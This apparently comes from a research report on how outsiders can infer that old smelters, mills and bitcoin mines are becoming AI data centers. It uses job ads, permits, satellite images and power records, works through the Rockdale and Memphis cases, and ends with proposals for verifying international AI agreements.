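The lower construction figure for Memphis comes from xAI's local project leader, who said up to 800 local people could be working there on any day. The higher one comes from a state senator who supports the project, and Oligarch Watch found nothing to back it up. The Hawesville forecast counts jobs rather than people on site at once. For comparison, Opportunity Louisiana's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence* gives about 1,000 workers at peak construction and at least 75 permanent jobs for the first phase of another large campus, which does not appear to be a conversion.

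Estimates of xAI's permanent staff vary even more. The local chamber of commerce first spoke of 320 jobs and then of more than 500, while xAI promises only "hundreds" in *Why we chose Memphis*. Oligarch Watch searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources and found 99 people. xAI later announced that it employed almost 3,000 people locally, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI celebrates nearly 3,000 headcount at Memphis site*.

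The last two figures probably describe different groups. The company's total included construction workers and cooks, and by then it may have covered several sites. LinkedIn is also a poor source for counting security guards or electricians, so 99 is a minimum. A rule of thumb from Virginia's legislative auditors, one data center worker for every 5,000 square feet, suggests about 157 workers for the 785,000-square-foot Memphis factory, well below the number the chamber promised.

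The factory's previous owner, the appliance maker Electrolux, employed 530 people there when it announced the closure, according to AP's *Electrolux to shut Memphis plant keeping Tennessee presence*. Electrolux had received $150 million in tax incentives and had aimed for 1,200 jobs.

Staff numbers are a poor way to estimate computing power, because a data center building needs someone on every shift whether its racks are full or half empty. Microsoft expects to need about 50 employees and vendors for each building. The construction crew is easier to notice. At Hawesville it will be larger than the smelter's old workforce, in a county of about 9,000 people. A parking lot that has been empty since 2022 should fill again, and cars are large enough to count in a 50-centimeter satellite image. But the crew could be building almost anything, so a full lot mainly helps to date work at a site that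 someone already suspects.

### Where to find the workers

| Source | How precise is the location? | When does it appear? | Who may be hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job boards | Usually a town, sometimes only a nearby city | From early construction onward | The owner or tenant, if a contractor hires |
| Union job calls | Often a town or a named project | Usually days before the work | The owner, behind the contractor |
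| Work-visa filings | Often a street address | Up to six months before the job starts, but published later | The tenant, though the form may name it |
| Job promises in tax agreements | The project site | Usually before construction | The tenant, if the owner signs |
| Layoff notices | The closing plant | Often years before the conversion | The future owner, who may not exist yet |

Job advertisements are most useful for locating a data center when it is in a small town. Fluidstack's *Data Center Operations, Network Technician Lead* (2026), a February 2026 ad from the AI cloud company, gives the location as Abernathy, a small Texas town where TeraWulf also has a data center project. Few other employers there could need such a person. In Memphis, the same ad could refer to many buildings. When the city's chamber of commerce announced xAI's arrival in June 2024, it refused to identify the location,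 and an ad that named only the city would not have revealed it.

Companies may advertise jobs under a larger city nearby to attract applicants. Apple posted ten jobs for its data center in Maiden, North Carolina, within a few days, according to *Apple Ramping Up Hiring for North Carolina Data Center* (2010). Ten more, probably for the same site, had appeared under Charlotte and Hickory over the previous two months. Most of the new posts were for running the building and gave little idea of what Apple would use it for.

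Contractors make the owner harder to identify from job ads. The construction company Fluor will build three data center buildings at Hawesville (Obando, 2026, *Fluor wins EPC contract on $4B Kentucky data center campus*). Many ads for builders there will therefore probably carry the name of Fluor or one of its subcontractors. In Memphis, xAI's affiliate CTC Property used technicians from Introl Solutions, a Chicago company, to lay out and connect the cables between AI components. These details are public because CTC Property sued one of Introl's subcontractors for posting photographs from inside the building.

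Local branches of the electricians' union refer members to contractors, and many publish the contractors' requests, known as job calls. A call usually names the contractor and the number of workers it needs, and often the project or town. If a rural branch suddenly needs several hundred electricians from other regions, a very large project has probably started nearby. Contractors that hire without the union don't appear in these calls, which is a serious gap in Texas, where much of the construction industry is non-union.

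Visa filings give the most exact locations. An American employer that wants to hire a foreign professional on an H-1B visa must first send the Department of Labor an application with the job title, pay and place of work. The department publishes these applications every quarter. The employer must also state whether the employee will work at another company's site and, if so, name that company, so the filing can reveal a client that a job ad would leave out.

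These visas generally require a university degree, so the filings may cover network and cluster engineers but not electricians. An approved application doesn't prove that anyone started work, and an engineer who works remotely will have a different address. Still, a few filings for network engineers at an old paper mill's address would be unusually good evidence of a conversion, because a paper mill needs few such engineers.

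Job promises are less informative when the owner seeks no tax break. Mayor Paul Young of Memphis told NPR that xAI had chosen "the no-incentive route", so the chamber's job figures did not come from a local tax deal. Pension filings are a better check. CTC Property reported 44 participants in its plan at the end of 2024, but xAI had a separate plan that may have covered other people in Memphis. These filings come out months after the year they cover.

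Layoff notices show which large grid connections may become available. Federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Century Aluminum (2022) announced its notice for Hawesville on June 22, more than three and a half years before TeraWulf bought the site. Owensboro Living's *Century Issues WARN Notice at Hawesville Smelter* (2015) reported an earlier notice in August 2015, but the smelter operated until 2022. Anyone who read the 2015 notice as a sign of a coming conversion would have been more than ten years early.

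### Has anyone found a site this way?

No published investigation appears to have found a conversion through hiring data. The Memphis count and *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) both began with known sites. The paper used job postings from 2007 to 2026 to study how data centers affect nearby employers. It also found that information-sector employment rose by 22 percent in counties that gained a very large data center. In principle, someone could search the same postings for unexplained clusters of data center jobs.

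Job listings have revealed companies' plans for whole regions, but not for individual sites. Data Center Dynamics noticed that Anthropic was hiring data center contract specialists in London and Sydney, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is building its first data center team outside the US*. The London job covered several countries, so it didn't help locate a particular building.

Investigators have had more success using other records to identify individual sites. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* starts with state environmental permits. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* linked Meta to a project in Piqua, Ohio, through a corporate filing in which the developer gave an address at Meta's headquarters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that news reports and social media posts could help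 reveal hidden data centers, especially when combined with inspections. Job ads could easily be added to that kind of search.

Hiring may give little advance warning, as in Hawesville. TeraWulf announced the purchase on February 2, 2026, and discussed training with a local college five days later. About 60 people came to its hiring event on February 25, three weeks after the announcement but more than four months before the news in July that Anthropic would be the tenant. TeraWulf had already told residents that the campus was for cloud and AI customers.

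A bitcoin mine is a more promising place to use the method, because its owner can start a conversion without a sale or a new building. An outsider could save every ad for a list of known mines and look for changes in the required skills. Reporters writing for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, repeatedly collected job postings to study how companies recruit, though not at data centers. At a mine, the first ads to mention fiber technicians or leak checks would be worth investigating. An outsider could easily miss an air-cooled conversion like IREN's, since it needs no leak checks and the technicians who installed the bitcoin machines may be able to install much of the new equipment too.

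## What did the trail look like at Rockdale and Memphis?

Riot's April 2026 job ads at Rockdale came three months after the company had named AMD as its tenant. A state construction record appeared before that announcement, but only by nine days. Rockdale and xAI's Memphis site are good tests of these traces because enough dates are now public to compare. The two sites differed most in their power supply. Rockdale already had a 700-megawatt grid connection, while Memphis needed new equipment for nearly all of its power.

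### Alcoa's land, but probably not its smelter

Alcoa made aluminum at Rockdale until 2008. Boyd writes in *Riot Signs AMD to Enormous Lease Agreement at Former Alcoa Plant Site* that Riot's bitcoin mine is on the former Alcoa site in Milam County, northeast of Austin. That doesn't give a precise location, since Alcoa owned more than 30,000 acres around the smelter, including a coal mine. Cleanview lists the bitcoin mine as 430,000 square feet of buildings on 200 acres, in operation since 2020.

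The mine's first owner, Whinstone, built new halls rather than converting the smelter's potrooms. It is less clear whether any of the halls overlap the smelter's footprint, but comparing aerial photographs from before and after 2020 should settle that. In either case, Rockdale is evidence of how a bitcoin mine becomes an AI site. The smelter's main legacy is probably the heavy power lines nearby.

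### Before the registration

In late 2025 Riot was pointing investors to Corsicana, its other Texas site. Kansal (2025), in *Riot Platforms bets on AI-era data centers as Bitcoin windfall boosts earnings*, reported in mid-November that Riot had begun developing 112 megawatts there. On the third-quarter results call, the company described Rockdale as an option for later that was still earning money from mining, according to a Chinese summary in Statementdog's *Riot Platforms Inc (RIOT) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. But a state record later listed November 1, 2025 as the start date for data center work at Rockdale.

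Riot also bought the land under the mine, which it had been leasing. It closed the $96 million purchase in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the transcript in AllMind's *RIOT Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, but didn't announce it until January 16. The purchase left a deed, which most miners that convert their own sites don't, so someone watching Milam County's land records might have noticed the sale weeks before the announcement. The purchase alone would have been weak evidence of a conversion, because it also saved Riot about $130 million in future rent.

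Riot Platforms disclosed in its 2025 accounts that, along with the land deal, it signed an agreement reserving lake water for the site until January 2049, at about $1.4 million a year. That is a long commitment for a company that writes off its mining machines over three years. But Riot already had a water agreement under its old lease, and it published the accounts after announcing its deal with AMD.

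### The Arbok record

On January 7, 2026, someone registered a project called "Arbok" with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, which reviews building plans for accessibility. The entry describes an addition to an existing building, Building G, and gives the scope of work only as "Data Center". The project covers 40,000 square feet, with an estimated cost of $75,057,018 and a completion date of May 15, 2026. The entry lists the owner as an individual with a post office box in Rockdale and the tenant as "Not Assigned", and it does not mention Riot.

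The address links the project to Riot. Data Center Map's *Riot Patforms Rockdale* gives the same street number for Riot's mine. It also lists a Bitdeer mine 0.8 miles away, apparently on the same road, so a reader who had only the road and the town could have picked the wrong company.

The cost was the best clue to what the building was for:

$75,057,018 ÷ 40,000 square feet = $1,876 per square foot

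Entries for other Texas projects in the same register give a rough comparison.

| Project | Type of work | Registered cost | Area (sq ft) | Cost per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbok, Rockdale | Addition at a bitcoin mine | $75.1 million | 40,000 | $1,876 |
| Core Scientific, Denton | Bitcoin halls converted to data centers | $635 million | 478,685 | $1,327 |
| Project Ditto, Corsicana | New data center for Riot | $400 million | 335,428 | $1,193 |
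| Crusoe Building 4, Abilene | New AI data hall | $292 million | 479,721 | $609 |
| Temple Data Center | New bitcoin-mining halls | $70 million | 133,274 | $525 |
| Sabey Building B, Round Rock | New data hall | $40 million | 77,000 | $519 |

Arbok cost 3.6 times as much per square foot as the mining halls at Temple, which is fair evidence that Riot was not just adding space for more bitcoin machines. The words "data center" are much weaker evidence, because the Temple mine's owner used them too. A low cost doesn't rule out AI, since Crusoe's hall in Abilene cost only slightly more per square foot than the Temple mine.

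The figures vary so much partly because owners seem to include different things. Riot has said its redesigned Corsicana building can support 168 megawatts. If Project Ditto is that building, its registered cost is about $2.4 million a megawatt, not far above the $1.9 million a megawatt that Riot cited in 2025 for the empty shells of its first two buildings there. The Ditto figure therefore probably leaves out most of the cooling and electrical equipment, while Arbok's seems to include much of it.

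### What an outsider could have inferred on January 7

A careful reader could have concluded that someone was adding expensive computing space at Riot's mine, that work had probably begun and that the owner expected to finish by mid-May. Riot's plans for Corsicana were already public, so AI or similar computing was the most likely use. The reader could not have identified AMD or the type of chip.

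The $75 million cost would have given a poor estimate of the power, since the lease turned out to be for 25 megawatts. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 million a megawatt, $75 million pays for about 6 megawatts. At Bajarin's $6 million to $8 million a megawatt for a typical liquid-cooled data center, it pays for 9 to 13. Floor area would have given a better estimate. If a 10-megawatt AI data center fits into about 2,000 square meters, 40,000 square feet (about 3,700 square meters) has room for roughly 19 megawatts.

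Riot delivered the first 5 megawatts to AMD that same month, according to the first-quarter call carried by Equibles, so the empty tenant field did not mean that Riot was building without a customer.

Texas requires registration before construction begins, but Arbok was registered 67 days after its stated start date and Project Ditto 16 days after. Perhaps Riot counts design or preparation as the start. Either way, anyone who waits for the register to show that Riot is about to build will probably find out late.

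Arbok and Ditto are both Pokémon characters, so searching the register for other Pokémon names might turn up more of Riot's projects. Nobody could have used this method in January, because the Ditto entry, which does name Riot, dates from May.

### From 25 to 50 megawatts

On January 16, Riot announced AMD's lease for 25 megawatts and put the cost of retrofitting existing buildings at $89.8 million, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center*. Compared with the state record:

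registered cost: $75.1 million ÷ 25 = $3.0 million per megawatt

announced cost: $89.8 million ÷ 25 = $3.6 million per megawatt

Riot's announcement doesn't seem to have mentioned Arbok, but it almost certainly describes the same work. The two share an address, and *Riot inks AI hosting deal with AMD for $1B* (Wang, 2026) gives May 2026 as the target for the full 25 megawatts. The $14.7 million difference could be equipment that Riot left off the form, or work elsewhere on the campus.

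The record also suggests that AMD's computers went into a hall built with tanks of cooling fluid, which Loadline could not establish. Riot built two such halls, including Building G. If the new space uses that hall's pipes and outdoor coolers, this would help explain the low cost.

It is less clear how much of the space is new. Riot called the project a retrofit, but the form describes an addition. A new 40,000-square-foot roof would cover about 37 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image, so comparing images from October 2025 and June 2026 should show whether Riot extended the building or worked inside it. No dated satellite images of the AMD work appear to be public.

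Riot finished the first 25 megawatts in May, on time and on budget, according to Riot Platforms (2026). To deliver 5 megawatts in January, it must have had the electrical equipment well before the announcement. Shipping records might not have shown that equipment, because Riot owns ESS Metron, an electrical equipment maker, and used its factories for the AMD project.

Riot's second-quarter results suggest that the full cost was higher than the $3.6 million a megawatt Riot spent. Riot earned $18.3 million that quarter for fitting out space for its tenant, AMD, in addition to $4.9 million in rent. If all the fitting-out was for the first 25 megawatts, AMD paid at least $0.7 million a megawatt on top of Riot's spending.

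AMD took another 25 megawatts in April. Oladimeji (2026), in *AMD Expands Texas Data Center Lease With Riot by 25MW*, reports that AMD has now used 50 megawatts of its 75-megawatt option. That appears to be a mistake, because Riot said in August that AMD could still add up to 150 megawatts, the remainder of the original 200 after two blocks of 25. Riot expected to deliver 10 megawatts of the expansion in November 2026 and the other 15 in May 2027.

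The expansion inside the old halls should cost slightly less than the first phase. Riot's total for all 50 megawatts is $170.2 million, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Riot Platforms Inc Earnings Call*. If the first 25 cost the planned $89.8 million, the second 25 will cost $80.4 million, or $3.2 million a megawatt.

Web searches found no state registration for AMD's expansion, which was under construction by August. Riot may have registered it under another code name, which only a search of the full register by address could rule out.

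### A new building for an AI lab

On August 10, Riot announced a much larger lease, for 191 megawatts over 20 years, with an unnamed "leading frontier AI lab", a company that trains the most advanced models. Bloomberg identified the tenant as Anthropic the same day, according to The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026). The Block had asked Riot to confirm Bloomberg's report. Riot expects to deliver 96 megawatts in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028.

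Because this is a new hall on the old land, Riot expects to spend $11 million to $12 million a megawatt, more than three times as much as on AMD's space. The whole building will cost $2.1 billion to $2.3 billion.

Riot had already cleared and graded the ground when it announced the lease, so free satellite images from the summer may well show the cleared site before anyone outside knew about the tenant, though not what Riot planned to build. Riot also named its main contractor, Yates Construction, and said Yates had worked with this tenant before. Even without Bloomberg's report, someone could have listed Yates' other data centers and narrowed down the possible tenants.

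Public web searches turn up no registration for this building either. That is unsurprising because Riot tends to register late, but a project this large should have an entry eventually. Another filing to watch for is an air permit for backup generators. The building will need them because it will be Tier 3, an industry grade for data centers whose operators can service any part of the power and cooling systems without shutting down the computers. By Bajarin's rule of 1.2 to 2 times the IT load, Riot would need 229 to 382 megawatts of backup capacity. That is 77 to 128 generators of 3 megawatts each, enough to form long rows in a satellite image.

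Even when both tenants have moved in, AI will use less than half of Rockdale's power. Riot expects to support 756 megawatts of IT load at Corsicana with 1,000 megawatts of grid power, a ratio of 1.32. At the same ratio, the 241 megawatts of leases at Rockdale would need about 319 of the site's 700 megawatts. Riot plans to convert the rest over time, and it has secured easements that might let it exceed 700 megawatts, according to Quartr's *Riot Platforms (RIOT) Status update summary* (2026). Until the rest is converted, an outsider's measurements of the whole campus's electricity use or heat would include a lot of bitcoin mining.

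### Why Memphis was easier to follow

In Memphis, xAI rebuilt a former Electrolux plant. An ordinary factory like this needs far less electricity than a smelter, and the substation next door could supply only 8 megawatts. xAI later requested 300, and nearly all the work it did to make up the difference was outdoors.

On July 9, 2024, the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published an aerial image of the site with its own labels, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. The city's chamber of commerce had refused to give the location about a month earlier. The labels marked the 8-megawatt substation northeast of the factory and a "future" 150-megawatt substation to the northwest. Only the labels were new, since the image dated from April 2023, before xAI arrived. Outsiders could now learn where the site was and roughly how much power was planned, about two months before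 xAI's computers were running.

In May 2025 the utility reported that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from the old substation and 142 from the new one. It was building another substation to supply 150 more and expected to finish that fall. A satellite image from October 19 shows a third substation southeast of the factory, about the same size as the northwestern one. The Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts.

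The inference was sound, but the test was easy because the utility had published the answer five months before the image. Matching substations by area could go badly wrong elsewhere, since their size also depends on voltage and layout. The Federation considers its estimate only marginally accurate because the northwestern substation supplies 142 megawatts, not 150, but that small error came from the utility's label, not the image.

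The October image also shows cooling towers alongside air-cooled chillers, a combination the Federation calls unique. Epoch AI's cooling model gives a range of 200 to 500 megawatts for the facility. The utility's total of 300 megawatts falls within that range, but the range is so wide that the number of chips is a better check. The site has capacity for 200,000 chips, which would need 240 megawatts at the rate for Nvidia's H100, about 6 megawatts per 5,000 chips. That is close enough to the utility's total to suggest that most of the grid power was for AI computers.

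Memphis is therefore a better guide to sites where the owner runs short of power than to sites with a live substation, like Hawesville.

### The 35 turbines

xAI brought in gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. Aerial photos taken on March 31, 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, showed 35 of them at the site. The Federation reports that in 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, and it considers the 35 a clear violation.

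Other accounts of the permits differ. The law center argued that xAI had no air permit for any of the turbines. The county health department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, had treated them as temporary machines that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. In these accounts, the number 15 comes from an application for permanent turbines that xAI filed in January 2025. This is probably more accurate, since it explains why the county approved 15 permanent turbines only in July 2025, but the county's permit file should be checked to confirm it.

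The disagreement matters more for deciding whether xAI broke the rules than for judging the traces. Someone relying on permits that spring would have counted at most 15 turbines, perhaps none, and missed at least 20. A sharp aerial image was enough to count them all. The photographs also affected the site itself, as xAI began to remove the extra turbines after public complaints.

The Federation counted 12 turbines in the October image and took this to mean that xAI was keeping to its permit. The image supports the claim that xAI had no more than the permitted 15 at the factory that day. It doesn't show how many were running or what they emitted, which air permits usually limit as well. It also doesn't show where the missing turbines went, and xAI was developing Colossus 2 in the same area.

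### The two trails in date order

| Trace | Date | Source | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis: labeled substation plan | July 9, 2024 | Local utility, in Federation of American Scientists | The location, and 158 MW of existing and planned supply | Turbines, chips and the later request for more power |
| Memphis: photographs from a plane | March 31, 2025 | Federation of American Scientists | 35 gas turbines | Whether the turbines needed permits |
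| Memphis: utility statement | May 2025 | Local utility, in Federation of American Scientists | 150 MW in use and 150 MW more on the way | Power from the turbines |
| Memphis: turbine permit | July 2025 | Federation of American Scientists | Approval for 15 permanent turbines | The turbines already there beyond those 15 |
| Memphis: satellite image | October 19, 2025 | Federation of American Scientists | Three substations, cooling equipment and 12 turbines | How much of the equipment was running |
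| Rockdale: land purchase | Fourth quarter of 2025; announced January 16, 2026 | AllMind | Riot's full ownership of 200 acres | Any plan for AI, until the announcement |
| Rockdale: Arbok record | January 7, 2026 | Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation | Building, area, cost and completion date | Riot, AMD, megawatts and AI |
| Rockdale: first AMD lease | January 16, 2026 | The Energy Mag | Tenant, 25 MW and $89.8 million cost | Which building AMD would use |
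| Rockdale: job ad for a critical operations engineer | April 14, 2026 | Riot's own listing | Backup power and probably liquid cooling | AMD and AI |
| Rockdale: AMD's expansion | April 2026 | Oladimeji | Another 25 MW | Which building AMD would use |
| Rockdale: lease to an AI lab | August 10, 2026 | Riot Platforms | 191 MW in a new building, with delivery dates | The tenant's name |
| Rockdale: press report on the tenant | August 10, 2026 | Bloomberg, in The Block | Anthropic as the tenant | Confirmation from Riot |

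## Can the traces together show that a site runs AI?

Riot named AMD as its tenant at Rockdale, and xAI publicized its computers in Memphis. When an owner says nothing, outsiders have to infer the site's use, and an old site with a large grid connection has many possible uses. Traces from several kinds of records can together show that a site is very likely a data center. Showing that it is an AI data center is harder, and no trace visible from outside shows what the computers are doing on a given day.

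### What else could explain the traces

| Use of the site | Traces it shares with an AI conversion | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted smelter or mill | Hiring, transformer repairs, steady power use, heat | Deliveries of ore, scrap or wood; air permits for furnaces; ads for the plant's old trades |
| Larger bitcoin mine | New halls, distribution transformers, fans or dry coolers, heat | Few generators; copper network cable; shutdowns when power is scarce |
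| Ordinary data center | Generators, batteries, chillers, fiber, technicians | Less power per rack; no AI chips |
| Battery storage | Transformers, switchgear, rows of containers with small fans | Power flows both ways; little heat; almost no permanent staff |
| Hydrogen production | Transformers, cooling equipment, steady power use | Rectifiers, compressors, gas tanks; permits to store a flammable gas |

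A restart is a serious possibility at any recently closed plant. Century expected its Hawesville stoppage to last a year at most, so the most natural reading of job ads there in 2023 would have been that it was hiring to make aluminum again.

Heat is a good way to rule out battery storage. Suppose a battery charges once a day at 100 megawatts for four hours and loses 15 percent of the energy over the full cycle. It loses 60 of the 400 megawatt-hours it takes in, which averages 2.5 megawatts of heat over the day. A data center that draws 100 megawatts gives off about 100 megawatts of heat around the clock.

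A hydrogen plant is easier to mistake for a data center. A plant that splits water with electricity stores roughly 70 percent of the energy in the hydrogen and must shed the rest as heat, so a 100-megawatt plant might have cooling equipment that looks right for a 30-megawatt data center. Someone who compared the coolers with the grid connection could easily mistake the plant for the first phase of a larger data center campus.

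Records of electricity use would be of limited help in identifying AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 10 megawatts does not identify an AI site, because smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also use power steadily. They cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. Developers convert several of these kinds of site to AI computing. If a closed smelter starts drawing 100 megawatts day and night, the owner may have installed computers or resumed making metal.

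An ordinary data center is the hardest alternative to rule out. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than 20 percent of data center power. The share has surely grown since, and AI is the most likely use for the biggest new campuses. But a 25-megawatt hall in an old mill could hold a bank's records or a company's websites.

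### Which traces point to AI

Power transformers, switchgear, stormwater permits and a large construction crew show only that someone is building something large. A fiber trench rules out only a few possibilities. Dozens of backup generators beside a windowless hall, with new cooling equipment, are strong evidence of a data center of some kind.

Power per rack is the best physical clue for telling AI from ordinary computing. An electrical plan that divides 25 megawatts among fewer than 200 racks, rather than thousands, suggests AI machines. Scientific supercomputers can also use very high power per rack, but few old mills are likely to house one.

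Job ads for people who connect AI chips are also good evidence, as is a tender that names the chip model and the site. A tenant's name is better still if the tenant does little except AI. But all of these are evidence of plans. To tell whether the site already runs AI, an outsider also needs a sign that the hall is operating, such as warm coolers or a report that the tenant has started paying rent.

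### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

probability of AI, given the trace = (probability of AI × probability of the trace if the site is AI) ÷ overall probability of the trace

The overall probability has to include every other use that could produce the trace. **All the numbers in this example are invented.** Of 1,000 idle plants and bitcoin mines with large grid connections, 50 are becoming AI data centers, so a site picked at random has a 5 percent chance of being one. An outsider then finds three traces at one site: a new power transformer, a permit for dozens of backup generators, and job ads that mention liquid-cooled racks and dense fiber.

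| Actual use | Sites at the start | With a new transformer | Also with generators | Also with the job ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data center | 50 | 25 (50% of 50) | 15 (60% of 25) | 6 (40% of 15) |
| Ordinary data center | 30 | 15 (50%) | 12 (80%) | 0.96 (8%) |
| Larger bitcoin mine | 100 | 50 (50%) | 2 (4%) | 0.06 (3%) |
| Battery storage or hydrogen | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0.8 (1%) | 0.008 (1%) |
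| Restarted plant or other factory | 120 | 36 (30%) | 1.8 (5%) | 0.018 (1%) |
| No major change | 600 | 12 (2%) | 0.6 (5%) | 0.006 (1%) |
| **All sites** | **1,000** | **218** | **32.2** | **7.05** |
| **Chance of a data center of any kind** | **8%** | **18%** | **84%** | **99%** |
| **Chance of AI** | **5%** | **11%** | **47%** | **85%** |

The transformer barely helps identify an AI site, because most of the other projects need one too. The generators leave little doubt that the site is a data center but do little to distinguish AI from ordinary computing. Most of the evidence for that distinction comes from the job ads. About seven of the thousand sites would have all three traces, and one of those seven would be an ordinary data center.

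This test would also miss 44 of the 50 AI sites, because only 6 have all three traces. A missing trace should lower the estimate, but rarely to zero. If the outsider found the transformer and then established that the site had no generators, the chance of AI would fall from 11 percent to about 5, roughly what it was before they found the transformer. It would stay above zero because some AI sites, such as IREN's air-cooled halls, began without backup power.

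The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If only 10 of the 1,000 sites were becoming AI data centers, the same three traces would give a 53 percent chance instead of 85 percent. Nobody has published a count of conversions that would settle the starting figure, so anyone using this method on a real site should try several.

### When two traces are really one

The calculation assumes that, for each possible use of the site, finding one trace does not make another more or less likely. This assumption is often false for real traces.

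Suppose a newspaper now reports that the site in the example will be an AI data center. If the reporter spoke to someone who knows the tenant, such a story might be eight times as likely at an AI site as at any other. Weighting the 6 AI sites by eight would give 48 against 1.05 others, raising the chance of AI from 85 to 98 percent. But if the reporter only read the generator permit and assumed the computers were for AI, the same story would have appeared whether or not the site was for AI, so the chance should stay at 85 percent.

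For the second trace, then, the number to use is its probability given the first trace:

probability of permit and story = probability of permit × probability of story, given the permit

An outsider has to work this out separately for AI and for each alternative. A story that rests partly on the permit and partly on a town official's remarks would fall between the two results. The easiest safeguard is to follow each claim back to its source. Several outlets reported the cost of AMD's first space at Rockdale, but the figure came from Riot each time, so the reports count as one piece of evidence.

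Two traces can also share a cause without either being copied from the other. Suppose 30 percent of bitcoin mines cool their machines in tanks of fluid. Those mines all have dry coolers and advertise for pump mechanics, and other mines do neither. Treating the two traces as independent would give 30 percent of 30 percent, or 9 percent, of mines with both. The true figure is 30 percent, so the mistake would make mining look less than a third as likely as it should.

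A second trace is most useful when it could have contradicted the first. The Federation of American Scientists could tell that Khazna's claim about its steelwork at Ajman was premature because the satellite image did not come from the company. For the same reason, Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining images with power records. A building that looks ordinary from above may still use a surprising amount of electricity.

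### What verification researchers propose

Governments that agreed to limit AI would face the same problem with higher stakes, but they could demand private records and send inspectors inside. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the optimistic case that large-scale computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it takes so much equipment.

Scher and Thiergart are less hopeful about finding the buildings. They doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and they think images may not even distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, though cooling equipment may help. This is harder still at a converted site, because the building was built for industry. Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking the chips, which come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants, to places where inspectors can count them.

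Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing a site's power use with what its declared chips should need. If an owner declared 5,000 H100 chips, which need about 6 megawatts, and the hall drew 25 megawatts, inspectors would ask about the other 19. They warn that the comparison is difficult when a site has chips of different ages or mixes AI with other computing, as a half-converted bitcoin mine does.

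Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mention a check that could help there. Bitcoin mining produces results that anyone can verify quickly and with near certainty. Assuming the mining machines use 20 joules per trillion guesses, 19 megawatts should produce 950,000 trillion guesses a second. Miners usually work in pools that record each member's contribution. If the pool's records showed only half that rate, either about 9.5 megawatts would be going to something else or the machines would be less efficient than the owner claimed.

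The main proposals from Baker and colleagues involve security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and information from staff. They treat suppliers' records, inspections of suspected sites, satellite images and public sources as supplements, because each is too limited or too easy to get around to be enough alone. At a converted site, some of these supplements could still fill large gaps:

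- **Suppliers' records.** Public trade data rarely give the building that equipment went to. A supplier could tell inspectors that it had delivered coolant distribution units to an old paper mill, which would rule out most uses other than dense computing.
- **Inspections.** Public traces could produce a short list of sites, and inspectors could settle each case by looking at the machines. In the invented example, they would have to visit about seven sites to find six AI data centers.
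- **Design checks.** Nuclear inspectors compare a plant with its plans during construction to make sure that it has no undeclared rooms. This would suit a new hall better than an old factory, whose drawings may be unreliable.

Interviews and whistleblower programs are among the quickest measures to introduce because they need no new technology. At a site like Hawesville, hundreds of builders and about 95 permanent staff would know what was going into the halls. Baker and colleagues expect people to keep building and maintaining data centers even if AI takes over much of the research work.

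### A plan to visit every smelter

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with old industrial sites. It proposes a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to restrict AI training. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

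The drafters suggest that inspectors might visit all aluminum smelters to check that none has secretly become a data center. Inspectors would begin on the first day with known clusters equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s. By day ten, they would be investigating every site with especially high or unusual power use, including smelters and desalination plants.

Scher and colleagues note that the transmission lines such large loads need are easy to spot in satellite images. At an old smelter, the lines add no evidence because they were there before. Current electricity records would be much more useful, since they would show whether a supposedly closed plant was drawing power. Governments may also be fairly willing to share these records, because they are less sensitive than most intelligence. Inspectors could not tell from the records whether a busy smelter was making aluminum, but they could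 find out with a short visit.

The drafters rate power monitoring as very useful for checking another country's clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which need roughly 10 megawatts or more. They give it no role for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. They rate supply-chain records as very useful even for clusters as small as 16. Inspectors would ask chipmakers, distributors and server companies for several years of sales records and compare them with what owners had declared.

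Sales records show who bought AI chips more reliably than they show where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, a much larger share than it has located in particular data centers. Epoch AI also cites Bloomberg reporting suggesting that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported. If a company bought 13,000 chips and owned a converted mill, inspectors would still need to count the chips at the mill.

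### Finding out what the computers are doing

Even a count of the chips does not show whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. An agreement might allow one and forbid the other.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to distinguish AI training from permitted work using a coil that senses the current flowing to a chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of readings and taught a detector to recognize permitted work, which here meant idling and running finished models. The detector then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training. In a test of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of forbidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

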